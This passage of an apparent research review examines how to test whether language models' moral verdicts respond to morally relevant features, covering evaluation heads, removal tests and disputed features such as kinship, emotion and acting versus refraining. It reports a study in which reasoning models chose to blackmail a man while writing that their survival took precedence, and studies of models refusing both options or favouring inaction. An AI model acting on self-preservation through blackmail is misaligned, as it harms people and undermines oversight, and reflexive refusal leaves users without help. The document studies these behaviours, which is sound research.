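| Another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence) | 107 | Inspecting the tent before a first camping trip | Forgetting the tent before a first camping trip |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

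Some pairs produce larger effects in almost every head, so the study compares shares. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, the head's share is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

The ten heads' combined share was not clearly larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, which is evidence against their specialising in morality. The ratio of the moral share to the other was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). Disabling the heads also weakened the models' preference for the better version by similar amounts on other norms and on moral pairs, with median losses of 28% and 23% when the prompt included "morally".

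Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to general machinery for evaluation, which the models use to judge a theft, a rude remark or a risky shortcut. This machinery may evaluate more than conduct, because without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

The heads still mattered when the cue word was absent, so they weren't just reacting to it. The cue word did drive the study's *features*, the patterns of internal activity already described. When the phrase ended in "morally", the features responded to harvests and other descriptive subjects 70% to 99% as strongly as they did to moral ones, and they were barely active without it. A researcher who took their activity as a sign of moral consideration would mostly be detecting the cue word.

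The models had information about which norm applied. When they completed "is a matter of", they favoured the human annotators' chosen standard 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight smaller models, interfering with the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

Because the models use these heads for both moral and other evaluations, we can't tell from the heads' activity whether a verdict changed in response to a moral reason. The models could still weigh moral reasons properly, using a general capacity for evaluation. The results may not extend to conversations, since the prompts were mostly short phrases, without the format that chat models normally receive. The ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models when the task was instead to choose between two labelled options.

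In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for internal signs of rationalization itself. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model gave the hinted answer, they classed its reasoning as *motivated* if it had answered differently without the hint, and as *aligned* if it had given the same answer. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity at the end of the reasoning trace distinguished the two better than GPT-5-nano could by reading the trace. However, the questions weren't moral ones, and they leave open whether the activity the classifier detects helps cause the change of answer.

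The classifier also depended on controlled edits, because its training labels came from removing the hint. Karvonen and colleagues tried three general-purpose tools for interpreting internal activity, none of them trained on such labels. The tools didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Their output usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two as cause and effect.

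### Removing the stated reason

These results suggest that we can distinguish reconsideration from rationalization by counting a stated reason as the cause of a verdict only if removing it changes the verdict. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes a similar check that builds altered prompts from the factors a model called decisive in its reasoning trace.

Suppose the user hopes that Dana did nothing wrong, and the model excuses her on the grounds that her flatmate had seemed low for weeks. The experimenter removes the low mood from one version of the prompt and the user's hope from another. The numbers below are invented probabilities of the verdict "acceptable".

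| Invented model | Full prompt | Without the low mood | Without the user's hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the stated reason | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Rationalizes | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Needs both | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The last model passes the removal test because its stated reason affects the verdict. But the reason is enough to produce the verdict only when the user wants to hear it, as with the selective reasoner who discounts objections. The experimenter therefore has to remove the suspected pressure as well as the stated reason. As in other paired tests, the experimenter first has to remove any other sufficient excuse from the story, such as permission.

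An experimenter can also leave the story unchanged and remove the reason from the model's reasoning trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this with four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail a man about his affair. Some traces contained declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model may restate a deleted idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared.

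Removing the declarations about survival in this way had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues infer that the declarations were mostly rationalizations after the fact. However, the threat to the model was still in the prompt and could have influenced the choice without appearing in the trace, so the result shows only that writing the reason down made little difference. For Dana, testing whether the flatmate's low mood matters means removing it from the story, because removing it from the trace tests only whether mentioning it matters.

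Replacing a sentence by hand can also be misleading. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written into traces to discourage blackmail, the effects were close to zero. Sentences with the same kind of message that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects. If an experimenter reverses the line "the flatmate never gave permission" by hand and the verdict stays the same, the new sentence may have had no effect because it didn't fit the rest of the model's reasoning.

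Sometimes no single sentence in a trace is responsible for a changed answer. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but was never mentioned. They copied longer and longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, as if the hint had slightly biased many steps. The word "Wait", which often marks a point where a model reconsiders, was 30% less common with the hint. A user's hope might affect a verdict on Dana in the same way, and deleting the trace's sentences one at a time could miss the effect. Removing the hope from the prompt and letting the model reason again from the start would be a better test.

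## Features whose moral relevance is disputed

Careful edits can show that a model excuses Dana because the flatmate is her sister, but whether the model passes the two-part test also depends on whether kinship is morally relevant. One disputed feature like this can reverse a ranking of models. In an invented test with 200 pairs of stories, 80 edits are clearly relevant, 80 are clearly irrelevant, and 40 add a family tie. Two models each change their verdicts after 60 of the clearly relevant edits and 8 of the clearly irrelevant ones. The first also changes its verdict after 30 of the family edits, and the second after none. The table gives $d'$, which measures how well a model separates relevant edits from irrelevant ones.

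| Invented model | $d'$ if family ties count | $d'$ if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to family ties | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Ignores family ties | 1.28 | 2.18 |

Published studies disagree about the moral relevance of family ties, vivid suffering, the difference between acting and refraining, and the age of the people at risk.

### Measuring the effect of emotion and family

Sauter and Schirmer built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice from 302 dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In the relational version, the hostages are "your family". The consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the researchers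 reviewed them. Not every dilemma suited every edit, so there were 138 emotional, 178 relational and 269 consequentialist versions.

Twenty-two models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, answered the dilemmas in November 2025 with reasoning switched off. Each version got 60 answers, spread over three question formats and both orders of the options. After the edits, nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequentialist edits had the largest effect and the relational ones the smallest.

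A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas gave the opposite order, with 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. That ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals for family (5 to 19 points) and consequences (4 to 13) overlap. The instructions told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured family and emotion.

| Average shift towards breaking the rule | Emotional edit | Family edit |
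|---|---|---|
| People (20 dilemmas) | 10.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 points | 6.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |

Qwen3 8B did better than GPT-5.1 if both features should count about as much as they did for these people, and worse if neither should count. Turning on reasoning changed each of these four model figures by less than 1.5 points.

Sauter and Schirmer call all three dimensions morally relevant and cite research showing that these dimensions alter human judgment. That doesn't establish moral relevance, since the order in which philosophers read scenarios also alters their judgments, and order is morally irrelevant. But Sauter and Schirmer also describe the family effect as a possible "partiality bias", warn against treating human judgment as an ideal, and leave open how much sensitivity is desirable.

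### Vivid suffering

Other researchers treat emotional content as part of how a dilemma is presented. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, mention it alongside tone and phrasing as something to vary in a prompt. The experimenters who put unpleasant stories before a dilemma used emotion as a distractor. But those stories were unrelated to the dilemma, whereas the screams come from the people whose lives are at stake, so one could consistently ignore the stories and respond to the screams.

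The screams might matter because they add information. They show that the hostages are in terror, which the original story doesn't mention, and a reader might also infer from them that time is short. Or a vivid description might correct an oversight, as a second look did for the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example. Someone can know that hostages suffer and still give their suffering too little weight until they hear the recording.

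But hostages who keep quiet are in no less danger. A model that responds to vividness as such will favour whichever side is described more vividly. Sauter and Schirmer added vivid details only about the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. They could also have described the gang leader's small daughter waiting for him at a window, and their paper cites evidence that vivid descriptions of direct harm push people towards following the rule. If vividness counted in itself, whether the killing was justified would depend on which true details the user chose to describe vividly.

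A 10-point shift could be correct if the emotional wording gave the model new information about the hostages' condition, but a mistake if the model had already allowed for their fear. A plain sentence such as "The hostages are terrified and begging for help" would help separate these explanations, because it gives much the same information without the drama. The study didn't include that comparison, or any control edits with irrelevant details, which Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge as a limitation. The emotional versions averaged 49 words and the originals 36. Extra text can change a verdict whatever it describes, so some of the shift may be unrelated to emotion.

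A few results look odd even if emotion is morally relevant. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, a mention of sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the choice of some GPT-4 and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, emphasising a patient's agony shifted people's judgments but not those of most models. Agony surely matters more than lost sleep. But the rule against killing is also stronger than a reason not to ban someone, so the contrast isn't conclusive.

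### Family ties

The family edit makes a cleaner minimal pair because it adds only a word or two on average, but it may still change how many hostages the reader imagines.

Most people think that relationships create obligations. A father who tossed a coin to decide whether to save his own drowning child or a stranger's would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), by contrast, attributes to utilitarianism the goal of benefiting as many people as possible, "regardless of who they are". One argument for this impartiality is that strangers have families too. A utilitarian can still approve of parents who favour their children, because children usually do better with such parents, but then the relationship matters only through its effects, much as distance might matter only as a proxy.

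Someone who rejects that view needn't approve of every shift that Sauter and Schirmer measured. An obligation to my family gives me a reason to do more for them, and perhaps to sacrifice a great deal, but it's less clear that it permits me to do more harm to other people. In the paper's example, a law-abiding citizen wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child. The gang leader's case is different, because his claim not to be killed is presumably equally strong whoever the hostages are.

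On this view, family ties should affect verdicts about smuggling more than verdicts about killing. Averaged over the models, the family edit raised the probability of breaking the rule by 4.5 points in dilemmas about breaking the law and by 4.1 points in dilemmas about killing. Family ties apparently didn't have the larger effect on lawbreaking that this view calls for, although different starting probabilities in the two sets could be hiding it.

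Whether a family tie should change a verdict also depends on a person's role. Defenders of partiality don't usually want a judge to acquit her brother, or a hospital director to keep a ventilator for his son. Sauter and Schirmer report that people hardly changed their verdicts when a family tie didn't override a professional duty, while models often overreacted in cases where people's verdicts stayed stable. A model also has no family of its own. If it is advising a parent, the parent's ties may be a reason for different advice, but a patient's tie to the person typing the request should count for nothing when the model is allocating hospital beds. Whether a test should count a changed verdict as a failure can therefore depend on the job the model is doing.

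### Adjusting a model's response

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that developers might want a legal AI system to be less sensitive to context and a personal assistant to be more sensitive, and they tested a way to adjust this sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of dilemmas, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the original from its activity on the edited version. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to pairs where the edit had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then added multiples of this average, from −5 to 5, to the model's internal activity while it processed 32 new dilemmas.

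Each unit changed the probability of breaking the rule by about 2.6 points in the emotional versions and 1.7 points in the family versions. Negative settings could cancel or reverse the effect of the edit. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points.

This may not be a control for sensitivity, however. Adding the same directions to the *original* dilemmas, which contained no screams or relatives, had nearly the same effect: 2.8 points per unit for the emotional direction and 2.0 for the family one. If a developer applied the emotional direction to every prompt, the gap between the two versions would change by only about

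$$2.6 - 2.8 = -0.2 \text{ points per unit}$$

The intervention seems mainly to change how willing the model is to break rules in general. Even if a control worked as intended, the developer would still have to decide where to set it.

### Acting and refraining

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Calling this a bias assumes that the difference between acting and failing to act is morally irrelevant. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. They used nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and 13 moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in the self-interest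 problems and endorsed inaction more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas.

Such results are hard to interpret when a dilemma changes two things at once. Baron and Goodwin (2020) point out in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in a standard dilemma, the option with the better consequences is an action and the option that follows a moral rule is an omission. A model that won't divert the trolley may be following a rule against killing or may just favor inaction. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a rule, which suggests that rules don't fully explain their choices.

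404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a similar pattern. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, for example staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people.

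Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though the five will die if she does nothing. If allowing a death were as bad as causing one, it would be hard to explain why she must refrain. Opponents point to Rachels's pair of cases, in which letting a child drown seems as bad as drowning him. Kagan warns that a feature can matter in one case and not in another, so neither example shows whether the distinction matters in general.

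Whether someone acts or refrains from acting affects people's moral judgments. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung combined 21 samples and found a large overall effect of 0.80 standard deviations (95% interval 0.52 to 1.09). Sauter and Schirmer's reason for choosing their features suggests that a feature is morally relevant if it affects human judgment. By that standard, the difference between acting and refraining would also be relevant, and the models' "bias" would be sensitivity to a relevant feature, though perhaps excessive.

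When acting would harm somebody, a preference for inaction is an error only if the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter morally. If it does matter, some preference for inaction is correct, and models that show a stronger one than the average American may favor it too strongly or may be closer to the truth. In the case of the hated job, resigning doesn't attack anyone, so a principle about causing harm can't easily explain why the models' altruism depended so heavily on what the person was already doing.

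A defender of a model's caution could also point to its ignorance, since a model that has read three sentences about someone's life should perhaps be slow to recommend changing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which cognitive biases a model should keep is itself an ethical decision, and considers judging a bias by how well it works in practice. By that measure, caution might be a good bias when someone is thinking of resigning, but it would be a terrible one when a child needs to be pulled from a pond.

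### Answering "no" to both questions

Cheung and colleagues found a second bias that is much easier to classify. The models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to take one option and when asked whether to take the other. In 404 Media's illustration, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, and the question is either "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" On dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception on the moral dilemmas.

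No moral theory supports both answers. You either leave the call or stay on it, so refusing both rules out everything you could do. Thinking both options are permissible doesn't justify the two refusals, because the questions ask what you would do, not what you must do. The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't justify them either, because leaving is the same action under both wordings.

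The two biases can look alike if an experimenter asks only one question. For example, both hypothetical models below answer "yes" to "Do you leave?" 35% of the time.

| Invented model | Leaves, when asked "Do you leave?" | Leaves, when asked "Do you stay?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "no" | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Prefers inaction | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions in a second study, with 474 people, and used the Reddit dilemmas in a third, with 491. The models showed both biases each time. Huang later separated the yes-no bias into its parts.

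In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that extra training had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. They conclude that chatbot training probably causes both biases.

The preference for inaction could be correct even though it came from training, since training can also teach a model to weigh something properly. But it appeared together with a habit of answering "no" that has no moral content, which is some evidence that the chatbot learned a general reluctance rather than a principle about harm. This evidence comes from a single family of models.

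### Whom to save

Xu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on four choices between strangers. The models had to decide whom to drive home on a snowy night, whom to pull from the sea, whom to throw out of an overweight hot air balloon, or whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed. The strangers differed in age (8, 35 or 70), race, colour, gender presentation, dress, looks or disability, or in two of these at once. Across 50,400 trials, the models tended to favour people described as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled. Xu and colleagues consider all these traits irrelevant to the choices, so they count any consistent preference as a bias.

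Research based on the Moral Machine uses a different standard. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the human participants in the original experiment, who tended to spare the young. If $m_k$ is a model's preference on dimension $k$ and $h_k$ is people's, the distance between them over nine dimensions is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k - h_k)^2}$$

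Suppose people's preference for the young is 0.5, and two models match people on everything else. A model that shares the preference has a distance of 0 from people, while one that ignores age has a distance of 0.5 and looks less aligned. Xu and colleagues would rank the model that ignores age higher. By the same distance measure, a model also looks less aligned if it doesn't share people's preference for athletes over less fit people, which few would defend as a moral principle. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* also compares newer models with human preferences.

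Giving weight to age has a more serious defence, the *fair-innings argument*. On this view, everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life, say 70 years. An eight-year-old therefore has a stronger claim to rescue than a 70-year-old, who has already had that span. Supporters of equal treatment reply that the 70-year-old also stands to lose all the life she has left, and that a rescuer should not rank people's claims to their remaining lives. They compare preferring the young to preferring one race.

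The comparison with race is imperfect because people who live long enough pass through every age. A rule that favours the young could treat everyone alike over a whole life, unlike a rule that favours one race. But someone who is 70 when the rule comes in would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited.

Fair innings also differs from the simpler rule of saving whoever has the most years left. Both rules favor an 8-year-old over a 70-year-old, so other pairs are needed to tell them apart.

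| Who needs rescuing | Equal treatment | Fair innings of 70 years | Most years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy 8-year-old and a healthy 70-year-old | No preference | The child | The child |
| A healthy 75-year-old and a healthy 90-year-old | No preference | No preference | The 75-year-old |
| An 8-year-old with a year to live and a healthy 70-year-old | No preference | The child | The 70-year-old |

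The models' choices in the two harmful scenarios fit none of these views. They mostly chose to throw the 70-year-old out of the balloon but to hit the 8-year-old with the car. Weight might explain the first choice, because removing a child would do least to keep an overweight balloon in the air, but it can't explain the second.

Traits can also indicate need. On a snowy night, an eight-year-old or a disabled person may be less able to get home alone, and in the sea either may tire sooner. A preference for rescuing them could be a response to that danger rather than a judgment about whose life is worth more. Favouring good-looking people is hard to defend in this way.

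A further difficulty is that Xu and colleagues' preference scores leave out replies that choose none of the listed traits, such as an offer to help whoever needs it most. Each score is the number of times a model chose a trait divided by the number of times it chose any listed trait. A model that declined to choose nine times and picked the child once would therefore get the maximum score for preferring children. On the equal-treatment view, the nine refusals were probably the better answers.

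The order of the options may explain much of the pattern. The models' main choices of whom to hit with the car were "8" and "Modest", which come first in their groups in the paper's list of traits. Their main choices for the balloon, "70" and "Luxury", come last. Of the four generally favoured traits, all but disability also come first in their groups. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the prompts, and their printed example keeps the listed order. Takemoto's results have a similar flaw, the uneven answer labels that Oh and Demberg found. If the models hit the child because "8" came first, they failed the test regardless of how age should count morally.

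## Ways to settle which features count

A single disputed feature can reverse a ranking of models, so experimenters need a procedure for deciding which features count as relevant. Experiments alone can't settle this, because they show which features change people's verdicts but not which ones should.

### Berker's circularity objection

The best-known attempt to draw moral conclusions from such experiments concerns two trolley cases. Most people think that a driver may steer a runaway trolley away from five workmen and towards one, but that nobody may push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed that the footbridge verdict comes from emotion and the driver verdict from slower reasoning. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer then argued that we should distrust verdicts like the footbridge one. Berker (2009),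 in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs their argument in four steps, given here in simpler words.

1. The emotional processes behind verdicts of the footbridge kind respond to how "up close and personal" a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So these processes respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So the verdicts they produce carry no weight, unlike verdicts that favour the best consequences.

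Step 2 is a moral judgment, as Greene and Singer both admit, and no brain scan could establish it. Berker thinks the brain research therefore adds nothing to the argument, which is just as strong without the word "emotional". Opponents can also use the same argument against people who look only at consequences, by saying that they ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the one and the five are separate persons. The old dispute between moral theories then continues as a dispute about which features count.

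In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that the argument needs a moral premise but argues that the science still matters. For example, research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the premise that race ought not to matter, which no experiment supports. But without the research, we wouldn't know that race was affecting the decisions.

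Greene makes the same kind of argument about the footbridge case. 31% of people approved of pushing the stranger by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole, but 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge, and 63% when the switch was elsewhere. Hardly anyone would say that using one's muscles makes a killing worse, so these verdicts seem to depend partly on a morally irrelevant feature.

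The two-part test has the same structure as the jury argument. The experiment shows that a firm's name changes how often a model breaks the law, and the experimenter adds the premise that the name is irrelevant. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, rejects most of Greene's later case for the moral importance of cognitive science, but doesn't dispute the jury argument. Lott argues against the claim that science can challenge our values themselves, for instance by tracing the taboo on incest to the avoidance of genetic disease. A good reason to condemn an act still holds wherever our aversion came from, and without a good reason we should probably stop condemning the act.

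So the circularity limits what the test can prove, but doesn't defeat it. Kumar and May (2019) say in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that an argument of this kind succeeds, in part, to the extent that its premise about irrelevance is more plausible than the belief it attacks. The premise that a firm's name doesn't matter is far more plausible than any verdict that depends on the name. But it is less plausible that kinship doesn't matter than that a father may rescue his own child first. A test that assumed kinship is irrelevant therefore couldn't show that a model is biased because it agrees with the father. It could show only that the model fails if kinship is irrelevant.

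Even an agreed premise doesn't settle which verdict to give up. Kumar and May point out that consistency requires treating like cases alike, which a model could do by condemning both the push and the trapdoor or by permitting both. They also warn against describing the difference between the cases too crudely. Muscular force seems irrelevant in itself, but it has a substantial effect only when combined with other factors, such as whether the harm is intended. A deliberate, active and violent harm may well differ morally from an unintended one.

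### What people and ethicists accept

The easiest procedure is to count any feature that changes most people's verdicts, as Sauter and Schirmer did, but irrelevant features such as order and race also change people's verdicts. Counting only features with large effects would exclude some of these. Kumar and May cite a review in which about 80% of people's moral intuitions stayed the same when the framing changed, whereas changes in intention and outcome often alter judgments dramatically. But a large effect doesn't guarantee relevance, since replacing a push with a switch nearly doubled approval in Greene's experiment.

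A better version of the procedure is to ask people which features count. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, reran two of Andow's experiments on the trolley cases, which asked participants whether the death of the bystander counts against acting and whether the survival of the five counts in favour. With Andow's wording, participants agreed that these facts count in only 70% of answers in one experiment and 66% in the other. Dabbagh suspected that some participants were instead judging whether the act was right overall. In a new version, participants therefore first said what the agent should do, and were then told to consider each fact on its own. Agreement rose to 90% and 87%, about the same as the share of participants who solved a simple puzzle about who is shortest.

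The new wording also removed an order effect. Under the old wording, 91% agreed that saving five people counts in favour of pressing the button if the button case came first, but only 62% agreed if it came after the footbridge case. Under the new wording, the figures were 95% and 93%.

People may therefore agree about relevance much more than their verdicts suggest. But Dabbagh tested death and survival, the easiest features to agree on, and the new wording nearly gave away the answer by calling the death "a negative aspect" of the act. People also had to evaluate each fact in isolation, which holists such as Dancy think is a mistake. They would probably agree less about kinship or vivid suffering, and a majority can be wrong about which features count as well as about what to do.

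One could instead ask trained ethicists, but the evidence that their intuitions are more reliable than other people's is poor. According to Daily Nous, philosophers often defend their reliance on intuitions by comparing their expertise to that of lawyers or mathematicians. However, order and framing affect philosophers' verdicts as much as other people's. The two experiments in *Moral Intuitions* found that philosophers' intuitions sometimes differ from other people's, but cast doubt on the idea that they are more reliable.

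Defenders can reply that certifying a list is a different task from having an intuition. Ethicists can read a story slowly, notice that a threat has cancelled a permission, and explain their decision so that others can check it. The two experts who checked the stories in MORPH-1K came to agree, though practice may have taught them each other's habits as well as the right answers. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a larger test, MoReBench, for which experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning in 1,000 scenarios. Ethicists seem well suited to catching oversights such as a missed threat. They are less useful for settling whether family ties matter, because they disagree about that, and the result would depend on which ethicists the experimenter hired.

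### Theories, rule lists and common ground

A moral theory can supply the list of relevant features. The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed ten moral rules, including rules against killing, causing pain, deceiving and breaking promises. He added questions to ask about any violation, such as what harm it prevents, what the victim wants, whether it is intentional and whether there is an emergency. This approach is more systematic than a survey and works for new cases, but it requires interpretation. None of the ten rules mentions privacy, for example, so someone has to decide whether reading a flatmate's diary deprives the flatmate of a kind of freedom.

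Moral foundations theory, another popular source, groups people's moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It is a psychological theory of what people respond to, so using it as a list of what *should* count has the same problem as counting whatever moves people. Many philosophers would also deny that purity counts at all.

Anyone who rejects a moral theory will also reject its list of relevant features. A model may fail a test based on utilitarianism only because its verdicts fit a different theory. This problem doesn't arise when the people who will use the model have already adopted a set of rules. If a hospital's policy forbids staff to consider family ties when allocating beds, the hospital can test a model against that policy without first settling whether partiality toward family is justified.

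An experimenter who wants to avoid choosing a theory can list only the features that are relevant on all the major moral views. The list would include the flatmate's free permission, since a utilitarian can count it as a sign that reading the diary will hurt her less and a defender of rights can count it as a waiver, but not the diary's colour. This procedure leaves out most of the interesting cases, and someone still has to decide which views are major. Views that agree can also share a mistake. For example, the free citizens of ancient Athens would probably have given little weight to a slave's consent if they had drawn up such a list.

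Still, a short list can expose serious faults. The models whose decisions about insider trading changed with a firm's name can be faulted without any disputed premise. Agreement needn't be unanimous either, since by Kumar and May's standard the premise only has to be more plausible than the verdicts it is used to challenge.

### The model's own principles

The experimenter could also ask the model which features count and judge its verdicts by that answer. If a model answers that family ties never justify breaking the law, but then excuses smuggling medicine for a daughter and not for a stranger, its verdicts are inconsistent with the standard it gave.

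Older models did badly by this measure. MINT Lab summarises a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. The models' answers about values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgments of the cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People's answers also left most of the variation unexplained, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the questionnaires.

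A more basic flaw is that a model with a terrible principle could pass. It could state that theft is worse when the victim is rich and white, judge every case accordingly, and get a perfect score. A model's stated principles may also be as unstable as its verdicts, just as the order of scenarios affected which principles philosophers endorsed. The reply is that the procedure still usefully measures whether users can predict a model's verdicts from the principles it gives them. To detect bad principles, an experimenter has to combine the procedure with a list of morally relevant features from another source.

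### What "values-agnostic" testing assumes

Tennant and colleagues check only whether a model's verdicts stay consistent, so a strict utilitarian and a strict defender of rights can both get full marks. But their method still depends on a decision about which changes a consistent model should ignore. Their distractors include the user's identity and emotional tone, while their genuine constraints include harm to stakeholders and violations of rights. A believer in special obligations might object that the user's identity matters when the user is the patient's mother.

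These are moral positions, but much weaker than a full set of correct verdicts. Suppose each dilemma has two versions and the only possible verdicts are "wrong" and "acceptable". A model can then answer each pair in four ways.

| What the experimenter assumes | Acceptable answers to each pair | Acceptable patterns for $n$ pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | $4^n$ |
| The added feature counts in the act's favour | 3 | $3^n$ |
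| The difference is irrelevant | 2 | $2^n$ |
| One verdict is correct for each version | 1 | 1 |

If the added feature counts in the act's favour, the verdicts can't be "acceptable" without it and "wrong" with it, but any other combination is possible. If the difference is irrelevant, the two verdicts must match, whether both are "wrong" or both are "acceptable". For 200 pairs, only one set of verdicts fits an answer key, while $2^{200}$ sets fit the assumption that the differences are irrelevant.

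A claim can be weak in this sense and still be controversial. "Kinship is irrelevant" permits exactly as many patterns as "option order is irrelevant", but far more people would deny it. The choice of which features to hold fixed also matters, because a model that always judged one race more harshly would look perfectly consistent in a test that never changed anyone's race.

### Reasonableness instead of correct verdicts

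Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid annotators, and only 28 assessed consistency. They think moral evaluation can't have a reference standard outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems.

Voting doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose three annotators agree that Dana may read the diary only if her flatmate is in danger and reading it would help.

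| Annotator | Is the flatmate in danger? | Would reading help? | May Dana read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained to match these majorities would learn an inconsistent view. Combining the votes differently, such as by deciding the two conditions first, would give a different answer.

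Snoswell and colleagues propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society expect each other to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Others can predict how such an agent will respond to reasons and plan for its errors. The proposal draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people can aim to cooperate even when they can't agree on the moral truth. The agent's justifications also have to be its real grounds. None of the 69 papers tested this, although removing the stated reasons is one way to do so.

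The proposal fits the two-part test well, but it doesn't supply the missing list of features that count. The experimenter still needs that list to tell whether two situations are "morally similar", and still has to set limits on "an acceptable range". But the proposal leaves the experimenter with less to settle. Whether a sister has a weaker claim to privacy can stay open, as long as a reasonable person could give the model's answer and the model applies it everywhere.

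Pluralism also leads Snoswell and colleagues to ask for *steerability*, the ability to adjust a model's moral outlook to its users or their community, within reasonable limits. Only 13 of the papers tested it. A steerable model could take its position on disputed features from the user. Changing a stranger to a daughter should then change the verdict if the user tells the model to respect family obligations, but not if the user tells it to treat relatives and strangers alike. The model should still ignore an instruction to count race.

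Steering could turn into sycophancy, since users might choose whichever principle excuses them. An experimenter can check for this by having the user state a principle and then describe two cases, one where the principle helps the user and one where it hurts them. A model that has adopted the principle will apply it in both cases.

### One model under three lists

The last procedure is to report results separately under each serious view of which features count. In the invented test below, each kind of edit was made in 100 pairs of stories, and each edit was strong enough that it should change the verdict if the feature counts. For the last five kinds of edit, every changed verdict moved in the expected direction. When stories were repeated without edits, the model changed 5 verdicts in 100.

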